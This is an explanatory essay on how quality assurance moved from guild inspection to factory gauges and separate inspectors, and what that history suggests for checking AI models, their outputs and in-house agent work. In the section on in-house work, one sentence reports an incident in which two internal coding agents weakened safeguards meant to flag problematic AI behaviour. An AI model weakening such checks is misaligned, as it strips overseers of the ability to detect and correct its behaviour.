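# How Quality Assurance Changed from Craft to Mass Production, and What Carries Over to AI

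## What is being compared when AI development is likened to mass production?

Quality assurance is everything that makers, buyers and outsiders do to give people justified confidence that a product will do what it should. When one skilled worker makes a thing from start to finish, much of that confidence rests on the worker's own judgement. Factories divided the work among many people and machines, and the job of judging quality passed to separate inspectors, measuring tools and statistical methods, and later to standards bodies, insurers and government inspectors. People now compare companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) with factories because of how many systems these companies release and how much work they use those systems to do. Which factory methods could carry over to AI depends on exactly what is being compared.

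### Craft production, mass production and a door lock

In craft production, the same skilled person shapes, fits and judges goods made singly or in small numbers. A locksmith working this way files each part of a door lock until it moves freely against its neighbours and the key turns smoothly. Exact sizes hardly matter, since the locksmith fits the parts to each other. But a bolt or spring from one lock may not fit another from the same bench.

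Mass production is making large numbers of similar goods with divided labour and machines, from parts meant to be interchangeable. Many house locks, for example, contain a row of small spring-loaded pins that keep the barrel from turning until the right key lifts each pin to its proper height. One worker runs the machine that cuts the pins, another stamps out the springs, and a third assembles the locks. If a pin is a fraction of a millimetre too long, the key sticks, and the assembler has no time to file the pin down. Someone therefore has to set the pin's length before anyone cuts it.

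That decision goes into a specification, a written or drawn statement of what a product must be or do. No machine cuts every pin to exactly the same length, so the specification also gives a tolerance, the permitted departure from the specified value. For example, a pin might have to be 5.00 millimetres long, give or take 0.05. Inspection is examining a product or part and accepting or rejecting it. An inspector can do this quickly with a gauge, a tool that shows whether a part fits its required size or shape, often without measuring it. A gauge for this pin could be a steel block with two slots, one 5.05 millimetres wide and the other 4.95. A good pin fits lengthwise across the wide slot but not the narrow one.

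Conformity means meeting the specification, and fitness for use means working properly in practice. A lock can have one without the other. If the drawing specifies a cheap steel, a lock can match the drawing in every part and still rust solid after a winter by the sea. A lock with a faceplate slightly thinner than the drawing allows does not conform, but it may work without trouble for forty years.

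Faults divide in a similar way. A manufacturing fault affects some units of a product, as when an assembler forgets a spring in one lock out of a thousand, while a design fault affects every unit. For example, burglars can open many pin locks by "bumping" them, which means inserting a specially cut key and tapping it so that the pins jump clear for an instant. If the drawing includes nothing to prevent this, every lock will be vulnerable, even if the factory builds each one perfectly. An inspector who compares locks with the drawing will catch the missing spring but not the bumping problem, because the vulnerable locks match the drawing. Somebody has to attack a lock the way a burglar would to find that problem.

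### How developers make an AI model

An AI model is a system whose behaviour is fixed by a very large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers write a training program that starts from random weights and adjusts them, rather than choosing each weight themselves.

To train the language models behind today's chatbots, developers first gather an enormous amount of text and program code. They split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The program then changes each of the model's weights by a tiny amount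 in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After trillions of such predictions, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and programming skill that nobody entered by hand.

A system trained this way continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully, so developers train it further to shape its behaviour. They collect conversations that show the behaviour they want and train the model to imitate them. People or other models also compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. When a result can be checked, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, developers use training that rewards successful attempts. Some companies also write long descriptions of how the model should act, which partly serve the purpose that a drawing serves for a lock. But nobody can yet read the finished weights as an engineer reads a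 drawing, and a model sometimes behaves in ways that its developers never specified.

During and after training, developers run evaluations, which test a model's abilities or behaviour, usually on a fixed set of tasks. These might be several hundred programming problems with known answers or a list of dangerous requests that the model should refuse. The company considers the results when deciding whether to release the model.

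Releasing a model mostly means copying the same weights onto many servers, which people reach through a chat window or other companies' software. Some developers publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Each response or action by the model is an output, and outputs depend partly on chance. The software usually draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities the model gives. If, after the words "the spare key is under the", a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 and "flowerpot" 0.2, about seven users in ten would read "mat" and two would read "flowerpot". An agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, can vary far more, because each step changes what it has to work with at the next. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can have quite different results.

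### Three things that could count as the product

An AI company therefore makes at least three things that could correspond to the lock: the model, its outputs, and the code and research that agents produce for the company itself. People who liken AI development to mass production do not always make clear which they mean, and the choice matters because each brings to mind a different part of the factory's methods.

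A company trains an AI model once and then copies its weights exactly. A faulty server or a bug in the surrounding software can still spoil the results in one place, but the copies themselves do not differ as two locks do. Any flaw in the weights reaches every user, which makes it a design fault by definition, even if it came from an accident such as a batch of bad data in a single training run. Examining a second copy adds nothing to examining one, so there is no point in sampling copies. The mechanism that suits a model is close examination of one copy, often by an outsider such as a laboratory that an insurer trusts or a government agency with the power to keep a product off the market, working to a published standard (an agreed specification or procedure that many parties use).

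AI companies make far fewer models in a year than a factory makes locks, but they release them quickly. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the laboratory's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers. The differences between successive models can be small. Neon scored 61 on the firm's index of general ability, one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. Even so, each release is a new model to examine, and at this pace a thorough examination that took two months would be several models behind by the time it ended.

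By contrast, a popular model produces vast numbers of outputs. No two need be alike, and some are good and others bad even though they all come from the same weights. Quality can also vary with the model's settings. Artificial Analysis ran Neon at two levels of "effort", which govern how much computing the model does before it answers. The higher setting scored better on the overall index but worse on a benchmark named GDP.pdf, with 28.0% against 33.4% at the lower setting. A single output can also be a substantial piece of work. At the higher setting, an average task on the overall index took Neon about 21 minutes and cost $6.44.

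This looks much more like goods coming off a line, which suggests using quality methods developed in factories. One is statistical quality control, which uses samples and probability to judge goods and the process that makes them. Another is inspecting every unit, which an AI company can approximate with an automatic filter that checks each response before the user sees it.

Whether a fault in an AI model is a manufacturing fault or a design fault depends on whether the units being counted are answers or models. If a model gives the wrong dose for a medicine once in every thousand times that somebody asks, it has a manufacturing fault when counted by answers, since some are spoiled and most are sound. Counted by models, this is a design fault, because every copy has the same tendency. Both descriptions are correct, but the first leads to catching bad answers as they come, and the second to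 changing the weights.

The third candidate is work that customers seldom see. Agents inside AI companies write software, run experiments and report findings, and some of this work is used to make the next model. In the lock factory, the nearest equivalent would be the cutting machines and gauges that the factory builds for its own use. A fault in these tools can affect many products, because a faulty gauge keeps passing faulty pins. OpenAI said in an incident report of 20 October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

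Work of this kind is suited to inspection piece by piece by someone other than its maker. Software companies already do something similar with code review, where a second engineer reads a change before it goes in, and with automated tests, which resemble gauges in that they give a pass or a fail with little explanation. Research is harder to check this way. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presents this episode as a sign of the checking that a surge of AI research could require.

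### How much agents produce inside AI companies

The best-documented figures on scale concern this in-house work, and they come from two companies that measure it differently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its figures in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Over the three months to 30 September, the average code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work and leave the line-by-line writing to Claude.

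It is less clear what the 90% measures because, as Montoro points out, Anthropic's prospectus does not define a contribution. It could be a line, a single change or a bundle of changes. The company also does not state how much of the generated code is used without a person changing it.

The factor of 45 looks odd beside an earlier set of Anthropic figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). A rise from eight to 45 in one quarter would be startling. The two numbers may well measure different things, since one describes a typical engineer and the other an average, and a few people running many agents at once can pull an average far above what is typical. Both measure the volume of code, which is not the same as the amount of useful work.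 When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, the median respondent put the gain in their own output at about four times. The upward trend is still clear, since Claude's share of the code merged into the company's main codebase rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often agents finish a job, which is a measure closer to quality. On research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reports. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote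 code for running models and serving them to users.

The rise since March could be due to better agents, researchers' better sense of which tasks to give them, or both. OpenAI cautioned that the researchers' choice of tasks may have changed. For quality assurance, the level matters as much as the trend. In October, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks either failed or needed a person to step in.

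The volume of this work is also large. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Running time is a poor guide to whether the results were any good, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

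Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take a person, and Claude supplies some of the ratings behind the estimate. On 5 November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

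Anthropic describes a loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next. According to Montoro, Claude writes and reviews code, generates and processes training data, and takes part in automated evaluations and safety audits. The same system therefore does some of the making and some of the judging, as the locksmith did in craft work.

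## How was quality assured before factories, and how well did it work?

A locksmith knows things about his locks that nobody else does, such as which spring he had to bend twice. The buyer sees only the finished lock and may need years to find out whether it is a good one. Quality assurance in craft economies mostly meant reducing this difference in knowledge, either by giving the maker reasons to be honest or by having someone else judge the work as well.

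### What the maker knew and the buyer could not see

The gap left plenty of room for cheating. Gary Richardson's *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (2008) describes how medieval tanners could heat their vats or strengthen the tanning liquor to finish in six weeks what should have taken nine months. The leather looked normal when new, but later hardened and cracked. A pewterer could stretch his tin and copper with lead. The pewter looked the same at first, but the lead leached into food and drink. Richardson roughly estimates that this cut the pewterer's costs by up to 20%.

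Among neighbours, a maker's reputation helped prevent this. Shops of the same trade often stood together in one street, where customers could compare their goods. But long-distance trade grew steadily from the eleventh century to the sixteenth, and people who bought from travelling merchants or at fairs rarely knew who had made the goods. A family might buy its cooking pots once in a lifetime, so buyers could not easily punish a bad maker by going elsewhere next time, and English courts refused even to enforce warranties.

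Apprenticeship was a way to assure the quality of the maker instead of the goods. An apprentice, nearly always a boy, spent years in a master's workshop, seven in many English trades, learning skills that nobody could fully write down. In many towns he then had to work for day wages as a journeyman and produce a "masterpiece" before he could open his own shop. The title of master was supposed to show that his judgement was sound, but often it showed less than that. Sheilagh Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* reports that in the mid-eighteenth century, the Paris goldsmiths admitted fewer than half of their new masters through a proper apprenticeship. About a third were masters' sons who had served none, and the rest came in through special "privileges".

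Guilds usually decided who could become a master. A guild was an association of the masters of one trade in one place, with a legal right to keep others out of the trade. Many guilds also inspected their members' work. The London pewterers' rules of 1348 called for three or four of the most skilled members to oversee everyone's alloys and workmanship. A member caught selling bad metal lost the metal. For a second offence he also faced punishment by the mayor and aldermen, and for a third he had to leave the guild for good. Such inspectors, often called searchers, could enter members' workshops. Goldsmiths' searchers carried a touchstone, a dark, fine-grained stone. They rubbed a suspect piece on it and compared the streak with those left by known alloys. Gold and silver also carried hallmarks, stamps that recorded where a piece came from and what standard it met.

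### One cloth from loom to buyer

The best-documented case of guild inspection is the worsted trade of Wildberg, a small Black Forest town then in the German territory of Württemberg. Worsted was a light woollen cloth that local weavers made for export. In *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital* (2004), Ogilvie reconstructs the trade from the guild's account books, merchants' registers and court minutes. The cloth followed here is a composite based on practices she documents from the 1640s to the 1770s.

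Much of a cloth's quality depends on the wool dealer and the spinner, who never see the loom. The dealer may take only a small fixed profit per pound, so he sorts carelessly and supplies cheap wool. Weavers and merchants cap the piece rate for the spinner, who is often an unmarried woman or a widow. Fine, even yarn takes longer to spin but earns her no more, so she spins quickly and coarsely.

Weavers took their finished cloth to the guild's sealing counter, where the sealers were fellow weavers who held the post in turn by seniority so that everyone got a share of the fees. The sealers checked little beyond the size of the cloth, and they seem to have used the counter itself as a gauge. In 1686 a merchant travelled from the town of Calw to measure the counter because he had heard that it was too short, which would have let undersized cloths pass.

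If the cloth failed, the weaver normally paid 15 Kreuzer, about two days' earnings. If it passed, it got a seal. *Seals of Approval*, Egan's archaeological survey of such seals, describes the usual northern European kind as two lead discs riveted together at the edge of the cloth, one on each face. An official stamped the lead with a die, leaving the arms of a town or ruler and sometimes the maker's mark.

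Cloth from Wildberg went to Calw, where, from 1650, a company of merchants and dyers held the exclusive right to buy and export the district's worsteds. The guild and the company fixed prices and quotas together. A careful weaver earned no more than a careless one, and the company had to buy his quota either way, so he had little reason to make good cloth. The company's members did not trust the seal. Merchants in the region were already trying to set up their own inspections in 1642, and they eventually won the right to inspect the seal and the weavers' workshops at intervals.

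In England, a royal officer called the alnager inspected cloth from 1314. He collected a few pence on each cloth for the king and attached a seal, without which nobody could legally sell a listed cloth. From 1464 the law also provided a seal marked F, for "faulty", to go on cloths with minor defects, so buyers could knowingly choose a cheaper, flawed cloth. F seals make up a larger share of the seals dug up at Salisbury, a provincial town, than of those found in London.

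The weak point was careless stamping. Only about three in fourteen of the late sixteenth-century alnage seals from Salisbury are legible. Buyers were used to seals they could not read, so counterfeiters left the place name off their dies. Egan has found many probable counterfeits in both London and Salisbury, which suggests large-scale evasion. He cannot tell whether the forgers wanted to avoid the tax, the inspection or both.

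### Goods that were hard to copy

Lead seals could be copied, and in most of medieval Europe the law did little to protect a maker's mark. Richardson argues that guilds instead sold goods with a conspicuous trait that outsiders could copy only at great cost, such as a colour, a weave, or the note a pewter plate gave when tapped with a spoon. Buyers could check the trait themselves to learn which town's guild had made the article, and the guild's inspections gave them reason to trust the parts they could not see. The names of such goods, like London pewter or cloth of Ypres, then worked as brand names do now. "Worsted" comes from the name of an English parish.

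Size was one such trait, because the dimensions of looms, tubs and stretching frames determined the length and width of the cloth. When merchants from Douai, in Flanders, asked the king of England to admit their cloth at its usual measurements, they argued that buyers recognised it by its size and that changing the equipment would be ruinously expensive. The wavy pattern of Damascus steel was another such trait. It came from traces of vanadium and other impurities in ingots that the city's smiths imported from southern India, and from a method of working the metal that scholars rediscovered only recently.

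Richardson's evidence that a good reputation was profitable includes the accounts of the English royal wardrobe for 1408–09. The wardrobe bought dyed broadcloths of identical size from several towns at prices ranging from £6 to £10.50 each, with no recorded difference except the town. But the cloths may also have differed in quality, since a clerk noting sizes and prices had little reason to record how fine the wool felt, and the royal buyer could feel it. The guilds' lawsuits are more persuasive evidence. Guilds spent heavily in court to stop outsiders from selling inferior wares under their names, which they would hardly have done if those names were worth nothing.

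The traits did not stop all imitators. Chemical tests on swords that scholars had taken for classic Damascus blades showed that one in four was a fake. Even a trait that identifies the town is useful only if the town's guild actually inspects.

### Did guild inspection work?

S. R. Epstein, the best-known defender of the guilds, thought in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) that guilds existed mainly to share the costs of training. They did enforce quality, but this was secondary, and town authorities or merchants could do it just as well. He later defended the guilds' role in quality more firmly, arguing that minimum standards reduced the variation that worried buyers, that most guild statutes dealt with quality, and that the many fines for bad work showed that guilds took it seriously. In *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy* (2008),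 he also objected that Ogilvie had wrongly presented Württemberg as typical of European industry.

Ogilvie thinks guilds mainly protected their members' incomes. She gives little weight to the statutes, partly because guild masters helped to draft them and could cite quality to justify keeping competitors out. Even on paper, only 19% of the articles in the Calw weavers' charter of 1589 dealt with quality, compared with 35% in a regional charter of 1611 and 12% in the national one of 1686.

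The fines were also mild. In the surviving Wildberg account books, which cover about 145 years between 1598 and 1760, Ogilvie counted 357 fines for quality offences, more than half of all the offences she could classify. The average was 0.36 Gulden, roughly three days' earnings for a weaver, compared with 0.59 Gulden for other offences. Epstein took the number of fines as a sign of concern about quality, while Ogilvie takes it as a sign that the penalties deterred nobody. The count alone can't show who is right, because it depends on both how much bad cloth there was and how hard the sealers looked. But only about two and a half fines a year for a whole weaving district is hard to reconcile with strict inspection.

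Direct testimony also indicates that the sealers were lenient. In 1660 one of the Wildberg sealers asked to give up his post, telling the town assembly that the sealing was going very badly and that "when one says anything about it one incurs great enmity". He had to live among the people whose cloth he refused. The guild in Gera, a worsted centre in Thuringia, saw the same difficulty and hid each maker's name from the inspectors. Exporters there were still widely ignoring the seal by the later seventeenth century.

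Sealers could also be too strict with competitors. In 1661 the Wildberg sealers refused to seal the cloths of the weaver Jacob Zeyher, calling them terrible, very cheap and harmful to the craft. Zeyher answered that his customers in Offenburg, in neighbouring Baden, wanted that kind of cloth and that he could not sell them any other. Nobody can now tell whether he was cheating them. If he was telling the truth, the cloth was fit for use even though it did not conform to the standard.

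Ogilvie's reading of the case rests on the economic argument that buyers need to know the quality of what they are getting, but that it need not be high. A guild that passes some goods and bans the rest takes away the cheap option, which poor people may prefer. The English F seal was much better in this respect. Some buyers broke the law to get cheap goods that guilds had banned. In 1662 a Bohemian court fined three villagers for buying cheap garments from tailors outside the guild. Such buyers had no legal remedy if the goods were bad, so a ban meant to raise quality could leave them worse protected.

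In *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds*, a reply to Epstein, Ogilvie denies that she relied on one atypical German district. She points to failed guild inspections in York, Gera and Valenciennes, and to eight worsted industries that did well with weak guilds or none. The West Riding of Yorkshire built the most successful worsted industry in eighteenth-century Europe on "cheap and nasty" cloth, which merchants and customers checked as they bought it. Fine goods did not necessarily need guild control either. *Information asymmetries and craft guilds in pre‐modern markets* (Caracausi, 2016) examined a large set of quality disputes from early modern Italy and found that a high-quality urban textile industry managed quality problems through private market relationships and fair sanctions.

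The London pewterers are the best evidence that guilds protected quality. Scientific tests confirm that London pewter contained less lead than its competitors' wares, and buyers could not see excess lead. But Ogilvie cites a study that found the same guild fined provincial makers "on the flimsiest pretext" and split the money with the Crown. Both findings can be true, because London pewter sold at a high price and members had a reason to protect its name from each other as well as from outsiders. Wildberg's weavers got the same price whatever they wove, so a good name was worth very little to them. Ogilvie has much the stronger argument about Wildberg.

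### What Ogilvie's database can show

Scattered examples can support almost any theory of guilds, so Ogilvie assembled 17,384 observations from hundreds of existing studies, covering guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries. She summarises them in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*. She classes 12,051 of them as qualitative, each recording a guild, or group of guilds, doing a particular thing at a particular time and place. The rest are quantitative.

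The collection is strong evidence against the claim that Wildberg was atypical, because it shows how widely a practice occurred and allows comparison between trades and regions. It can also correct the standard picture of craft life. For example, 60% of the Italian guilds had no training requirements.

However, the collection is not a random sample of what guilds did. It includes an event only if somebody wrote it down, the document survived, and a later historian found it interesting. Quarrels and fines produced more records than a searcher approving a good pot, so the collection probably overrepresents conflict and wrongdoing. Its thousands of records describe guild behaviour, so they cannot show how many bad pots reached buyers, or how many more would have done so without the searchers. Ogilvie notes that weak guilds and fast economic growth went together, but that this does not prove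 one caused the other.

### What went when the work was divided

The craft system of quality assurance that early factory owners replaced had not reliably kept bad goods from buyers. Guild inspectors sometimes caught faults that customers could not see, but at other times they passed a neighbour's bad cloth or blocked cheap cloth that people wanted.

The division of labour did remove the person who understood the whole product and answered for it. Some trades had lost that person long before factories. In Wildberg the spinner, the weaver and the dyer were already different people, and the cloth was poor partly because the spinner earned nothing extra for the yarn the weaver needed. But if one locksmith filed every part of a lock and the key sticks, the customer can take the lock back to him, and he can find the cause and has nobody else to blame. In a lock factory, the key can stick even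 if every worker did a proper job and the separate inspector passed every part.

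## Why did factories make inspection a separate job?

A key can stick in a lock whose parts all passed inspection, because an inspector judges the parts one at a time and whether the key turns depends on how they fit together. Suppose the drawing gives the bolt a thickness of 10.00 millimetres and its slot a width of 10.10, each with a tolerance of 0.05 either way. The thickest bolt that an inspector may pass measures 10.05 millimetres, and so does the narrowest slot. If an assembler picks up those two, they will barely go together. The thinnest bolt in the widest slot will have 0.20 millimetres to spare and rattle. Errors also add up when parts lie end to end, so if each of five parts is 0.05 millimetres too long, the whole row can be 0.25 too long.

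A locksmith who fits his own parts can adjust them to each other, but in a factory the person who cuts the bolt may never see the slot it goes into. Someone has to choose sizes that will work for every pairing and check each part against them.

### Checking a part without measuring it

Gun factories met this problem early because armies wanted thousands of identical weapons. The Springfield Armory in Massachusetts made muskets, and later rifles, for the US Army from the 1790s. At first its inspectors relied mainly on their eyes, though they also weighed the barrel, fired it with a test charge and tried the lock (the firing mechanism). Plenty of bad work got through. An industrial history of the Armory prepared for the National Park Service describes one of the earliest muskets, which had an unevenly bored barrel more than a pound too heavy, a breech plug that was too short and a ramrod of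 poor steel.

By about 1808 the Army had adopted the "pattern arm", a finished gun for makers to copy, but this left open how close the copies had to be and how to compare them with the pattern. After 1815 the Ordnance Department, the Army branch that supplied its weapons, pushed for muskets with interchangeable parts. Some officers argued that soldiers could then mend a broken gun with parts from another. National Park Service historians found little sign that interchangeable parts helped with repairs in the field, and government armories and arsenals repaired most small arms until after the First World War. The officers directly responsible for muskets were more immediately concerned with making sure that the guns they got from the Armory and private contractors were good.

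With a gauge, an inspector or the worker who made a part can test that part alone. If every bolt fits the bolt gauge, every slot fits the slot gauge, and the two gauges are correctly matched, any bolt will fit any slot. Another way to test interchangeability is to take several guns apart, mix up the pieces and build new guns from them. This makes a convincing demonstration, but a factory can't rely on it because it reveals a bad part only after all the others are finished.

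In 1821 Colonel George Bomford, the head of the Ordnance Department, asked the Armory's superintendent, Roswell Lee, for a set of gauges for inspectors. He wanted two plugs for the bore of the barrel, one that would pass through and one that would not enter. This is a go/no-go gauge, and it checks a hole the way a block with two slots checks a lock pin. The bore is wide enough if the "go" plug passes and narrow enough if the "no-go" plug stays out. In a surviving set of gauges for the Army's 1841 rifle, the two plugs differ by 0.009 inches (0.23 mm).

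Most early gauges left more to the inspector. A "receiving gauge" was a mould cut to the outline of a part. A part that would not go in was too big, but the inspector had to judge how loosely it could sit before it was too small. In *Tool of the Month*, a column from the American Precision Museum in Vermont, Alexander describes a mould like this in a set of rifle gauges from about 1849, used by the Vermont gunmakers Robbins & Lawrence. He wonders whether inspectors felt around the edge with a thin strip of metal. He counted 83 holes and 89 slots in the set, none of them labelled.

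Gauges were also slow to make. In 1834 the Springfield Armory owned one straight edge and no instrument marked in units of length. A gauge maker filed a piece of metal and tried it against the pattern gun until the fit felt right, and if he took off too much he had to start again. A year after Bomford's order, Lee had still not finished the set.

### How long interchangeable parts took

Major James Dalliba reported in 1819 that every Springfield worker had gauges for the parts he made, but an examination in 1828 suggests otherwise. Two officials at the Pittsburgh Arsenal examined 100 Springfield muskets from 1819 and 1820 and took about 280 measurements on each lock. They made a hardwood mould from one lockplate, the flat plate that carries the firing mechanism, and tried the others in it, but only ten fitted. They also swapped parts among five locks, which allowed twenty exchanges for each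 kind of part. The mainsprings worked in 14 of the twenty exchanges, the hammers in three, and the pans, which held the priming powder, in none.

Yet all but one of the 100 locks worked, though some triggers needed a pull of 7 pounds and others 27. Workers had evidently fitted each lock by hand, as a locksmith would. Dalliba may have been describing what the Armory hoped to do.

John Hall made faster progress. A New England gunmaker, he signed a contract in 1819 to make 1,000 rifles of his own design for the War Department and set up his works in an old sawmill at Harpers Ferry, the site of the other federal armory. He spent several years there building machines to cut metal parts accurately, according to a National Park Service account. Alexander points out that skilled men still had to finish his first rifles with files because the machines could not. By 1832 an Ordnance Department colonel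 could write that machines did almost everything.

Hall also used 63 gauges, and by 1827 the Ordnance Department recognised his rifles as interchangeable. By 1834 Simeon North, a Connecticut gunmaker who had designed his own gauges, was making rifles interchangeable with Hall's. Many claims of interchangeability from the period have turned out to be exaggerated, but a little physical evidence supports this one. In 1987 a curator and a Yale professor found that a breech block made at Harpers Ferry in 1838 could be swapped with one North had made in 1832.

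Springfield caught up over the next two decades. It had 382 gauges in 1834 and 754 in 1842, enough for every worker who brought a part to its final size. Workers still did much of the shaping by hand, since a worker with a file can match a gauge as well as a machine can. By 1849 the lock parts were so alike that workers could harden them before assembly. This was a demanding test of uniformity because a file hardly cuts hardened steel, so an assembler could do little to correct a bad fit.

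This effort did not make guns cheaper, at least before the Civil War. The Army paid for uniformity, and private gunmakers pursued it only as far as they found it profitable.

### Whose judgement decided the pay

Once workers had gauges, the Armory could tie their pay to quality. Most workers earned a fixed price per piece, and the Armory deducted money for pieces that failed. In principle this was fairer than the old system, because a worker could test his part before handing it in and no longer depended on an inspector's taste. But with most gauges, someone still had to decide whether the fit was good enough, so the inspector kept a great deal of power over workers' wages.

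The National Park Service historians infer that by 1835 the Springfield Armory was using 100% inspection, in which someone gauged every part after each step that set one of its dimensions. Inspectors appear in the Armory's work returns from 1830, but they made up a significant share of the labour in a gun only after 1860. That share was 9% by 1878 and 7% in 1898.

Factories made inspection a separate job, even where each worker had a gauge, because a worker who loses money on a bad part has a reason to call a doubtful one good. So does his foreman, if the foreman has to answer for the shop's output. At Springfield the inspectors worked inside the shops and under the foremen, which invited favouritism, pressure from above and workers hiding their spoiled parts. Nobody knows how common these problems were, but they worried the Army.

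In 1841 a board of inspection singled out the Watershops, the water-powered workshops by the river, which were far away and hard for the superintendent to oversee. The board wanted to replace the four inspectors there with one better-paid man who would report directly to the superintendent. The foremen would serve as his assistants, which would have left them judging work from their own shops. The Armory probably never carried out the plan.

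Between 1906 and 1908, a chief inspector and his staff became an independent unit outside the foremen's control. They worked in separate rooms and were not allowed contact with workers on the shop floor. By 1911, workers also had to end each day by handing in everything they had been issued, finished or not, so that nobody could quietly get rid of a spoiled part.

Separate rooms dealt with the favouritism but delayed the discovery of faults. When a cutting tool goes blunt, an inspector at the machine can stop the work after a few bad parts, but one in another room doesn't find out until the tray arrives. Shop-floor inspection seems to have ended at Springfield until a manufacturing crisis during the Second World War brought it back.

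Outside inspection could also be expensive for the manufacturer. Richard Lawrence of Robbins & Lawrence recalled that in making government rifles, the firm expected to lose about 38% to bad material and workmanship. Alexander takes this to mean that more than a third of the work failed inspection. Then the California gold rush created great demand for guns, and the firm sold its second-quality work, mixed with good work, at the full government price. Lawrence believed that this saved the company from financial disaster. The miners may have found the guns usable, or they may have been unable to tell what they were buying.

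### Inspection in Taylor's scheme and on Ford's line

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who reorganised factories, included inspectors in a wider theory of management. In *Shop Management* (1903), he proposed dividing the traditional foreman's job among eight specialised bosses, four of whom worked on the shop floor. The gang boss prepared each job, the speed boss made sure the machines ran as fast as they should, and the repair boss looked after them. The inspector was responsible for quality, and both the workers and the speed boss had to finish the work to his satisfaction.

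Taylor wanted to take as much planning as possible away from the workers, partly so that less skilled and cheaper men could run the machines. He wrote that about 95% of the men running the rough-cutting machines in the Bethlehem Steel Company's machine shop had trained up from labouring jobs. Many of these men would not have been able to judge the work as a machinist could, so the factory needed somebody else to do it.

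As a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1882–83, Frederick Taylor introduced an inspector with orders to deal directly with the workers instead of going through the gang boss. He thought that in a large shop the inspectors should have their own chief. If an inspector and a speed boss could not settle a dispute, it would go to their chiefs and then to the assistant superintendent, so the speed boss could not simply overrule the inspector. The chiefs also had to help the bosses under them stand firm, because many of the workers were the bosses' close friends. The Wildberg sealer who complained in 1660 of the enmity he incurred had no chief to support him in this way.

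Taylor insisted that factories introduce the inspector first and get the whole inspection system running smoothly before managers pushed the men to produce more. Otherwise, he warned, quality would probably fall as quantity rose.

Many factories seem to have put speed ahead of quality at first. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, the new emphasis on productivity harmed quality, and managers tried to restore the balance by moving inspectors out of the production departments and into a central inspection department under a chief inspector. Production supervisors bitterly opposed this, which suggests that they had valued their control over the people who judged their output.

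Taylor's inspector worked on the shop floor, whereas Springfield's new inspectors had to stay away from it. An inspector who talks to the workers can help them stop making bad parts, but one who never meets them is harder to persuade or bully. In both arrangements, the inspector answered to someone other than the person in charge of output.

Ford's moving assembly line at Highland Park, Michigan, depended on parts that fitted the first time. In 1913 the company combined interchangeable parts and divided labour with moving the work to the workers (The Henry Ford, *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops*, 2021). Until then, car makers had usually assembled cars in one spot, filing parts to size as they went and doing a lot of repairs at the end. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes the production methods later associated with Toyota, says labour productivity in Ford's final assembly rose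 900% between 1913 and 1915. The moving line, the division of labour and the end of filing came together, so the figure does not show how much of the rise came from better-fitting parts. But a worker on a moving line has no time to file, so bad parts have to be found and removed before they reach him.

Rifle makers had a similar experience in the First World War. Winchester and Remington made the 1914 Enfield rifle for Britain by "selective assembly", in which skilled men searched piles of parts for ones that fit together. When the United States ordered a version for its own troops in 1917, the Ordnance Department insisted on interchangeable parts. One man could then assemble more than five times as many rifles. The price also fell, from $42 and later $30 for the British rifle to about $26 for the American one, though by then the British contracts had paid for most of the equipment.

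Frederick Colvin, an editor of the trade journal *American Machinist* who studied the Springfield factory closely, thought the Ordnance Department took interchangeability too far. He believed it seldom paid to make every part interchangeable, especially parts that wear, since a replacement has to allow for the wear anyway. He praised Henry Ford for making only the subassemblies of the Liberty aircraft engine interchangeable. A mechanic replaces a subassembly as a unit, so the parts inside it need to fit only each other.

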